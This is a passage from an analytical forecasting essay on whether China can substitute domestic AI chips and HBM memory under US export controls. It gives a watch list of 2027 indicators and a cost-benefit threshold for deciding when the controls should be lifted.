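The price row lowers the forecast slightly because Chinese chips with HBM have become more expensive along with their memory, and Popa notes that Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations as chip supply tightened. Processor smuggling isn't evidence of whether China can make memory. The gap in computing power gets a ratio of 1 because the starting probability already accounts for it.

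The product of the ratios is between 0.4 and 1.15, which gives a central forecast of about 3 per cent, with a range of 1 to 11 per cent. The range is wide mainly because the starting probability is a guess.

If the question were only whether Chinese chips would supply half of what Chinese firms add, the probability would be far higher. Washington could bring that about by closing the smuggling and rental channels. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have also begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips, according to 方 (2026), *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, a Taiwanese news article that cites Reuters.

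### What to watch in 2027

The last column shows where each reading would move the central forecast of 3 per cent if it were the only news.

| What to check | When | Reading that would change the forecast | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT's limited production of HBM3E | January, then quarterly | Still not started by the end of March | 2% |
| The same | Mid-2027 | Several customers selling chips with it, at a yield of 50% or more | 8% |
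| CXMT's wafers for HBM | End of 2027 | 80,000 a month or more, against a forecast of 55,000 | 10% |
| Memory inside Huawei's Ascend 960DT | First teardown after launch | Chinese HBM in every unit examined | 5% |
| Chinese and US rents for a B300 | Monthly, above all after 17 February | Chinese rent falls to the US level while Ascend prices and orders hold | 5% |
| US licences for Blackwell chips | Any time | Sales in large numbers to China | 2% |
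| Aishengna's immersion machines | End of 2027 | SMIC or CXMT reorders | 3%, but higher for the 2030s |

The three CXMT rows describe the same factories, so an analyst should not simply multiply their effects. CXMT has sent customers a standard version of its HBM3E and another meant to improve yields, so knowing which one they order will help.

*China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that Huawei brought the Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027. A launch on time would show that Huawei can design a chip quickly. The chip's memory would be more informative, but Huawei may not reveal where it comes from. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company already ships HBM under its own name without identifying the maker.

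B300 rents in China have risen by nearly 10 per cent since mid-November, while an American index fell by 7 per cent between October and late November. The ratio between them has therefore risen by almost a fifth, although the two periods don't match exactly. 方 also reports that, according to a Shenzhen reseller, B300 servers were out of stock and buyers who wanted immediate delivery had to choose among the H200, H100 and A100. If that is right, hardly anyone can buy a B300 server, and rents are a better series to follow than the quoted price of $3 million.

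President Trump has said that the United States might allow Blackwell sales to China in two to three years, once newer hardware is available. Those sales would make it harder for Chinese chips to supply half of China's additions, so the forecast would fall even though Washington had given up much of its leverage. A forecaster should record the drop as a change of policy, not as proof that the controls held.

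The 3 per cent forecast can't be scored until 2029, and one result will be weak evidence of how good the method is. If the answer is no, a forecast of 3 per cent scores 0.0009 and one of 15 per cent scores 0.0225, so both would look good. Putting a probability on each row of the watch list now would produce half a dozen scores by the end of 2027.

### The cost of being wrong

A government can drop controls that still work, or keep controls that no longer deny anything and only cost its own companies. If the harm from the first error is D and the harm from the second is K, dropping the controls makes sense only when the probability that leverage has gone is higher than

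D ÷ (D + K)

If keeping useless controls and dropping working ones are equally harmful, the threshold for dropping controls is 50 per cent. If dropping working controls does three times as much harm, the threshold is 75 per cent. At the top of the range above, 11 per cent, a government should drop the controls only if it thinks that keeping useless controls does at least eight times as much harm as dropping working ones. The 11 per cent covers only Chinese substitution. If leverage is being lost through leakage, better enforcement is an alternative to repeal because it can restore that leverage.

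Rhodium Group's scenarios come closest to an estimate of D. In them, choosing deals over strict enforcement would more than triple China's relative position in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but would less than double it if production grows fast. Dropping the controls therefore does the most harm when they still work. The harm would be larger still if AI systems that build their successors gave the leader a decisive advantage.

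Anthropic argues that the controls have been "incredibly successful" and that Chinese laboratories stay close through loopholes and by extracting American companies' innovations. But it competes with those laboratories and gains if they are short of chips. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated K as a $50 billion market, and he also had a stake in his estimate, because Nvidia would have earned most of that money. When Washington allowed H200 sales, Nvidia sold only $2.4 billion worth in its best quarter, partly because Beijing was holding buyers back. Removing the controls would therefore not have brought in $50 billion a year.

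K includes more than lost sales. The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, lists compliance costs and the risk that foreign companies will take American firms' international markets, but gives no figures. In the longer term, the controls may finance China's substitutes, and keeping them too long would then destroy some of the leverage they were meant to preserve. The controls could both help maintain American dominance over ten years and raise China's presence in the industry, and the Kent Clark Center asked about the two effects separately in a poll of economists.

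The harm from keeping controls is easier to measure than the harm from lifting them. After 1999 American satellite makers could count the sales they had lost, and a government survey added them up. Nobody could similarly total what China would have done with the satellites it couldn't buy. Relying on the available numbers therefore tends to overstate the cost of keeping controls.

Governments can avoid some of this by deciding item by item. By 2022 Japan had lost most of its leverage over hydrogen fluoride but kept most of it over photoresist, so a single decision covering both would have been wrong for one. For AI chips, the H200 is the obvious candidate for an early review, because it is older and Washington has already licensed it. The restrictions on HBM should be among the last lifted as long as no Chinese company makes it in volume.
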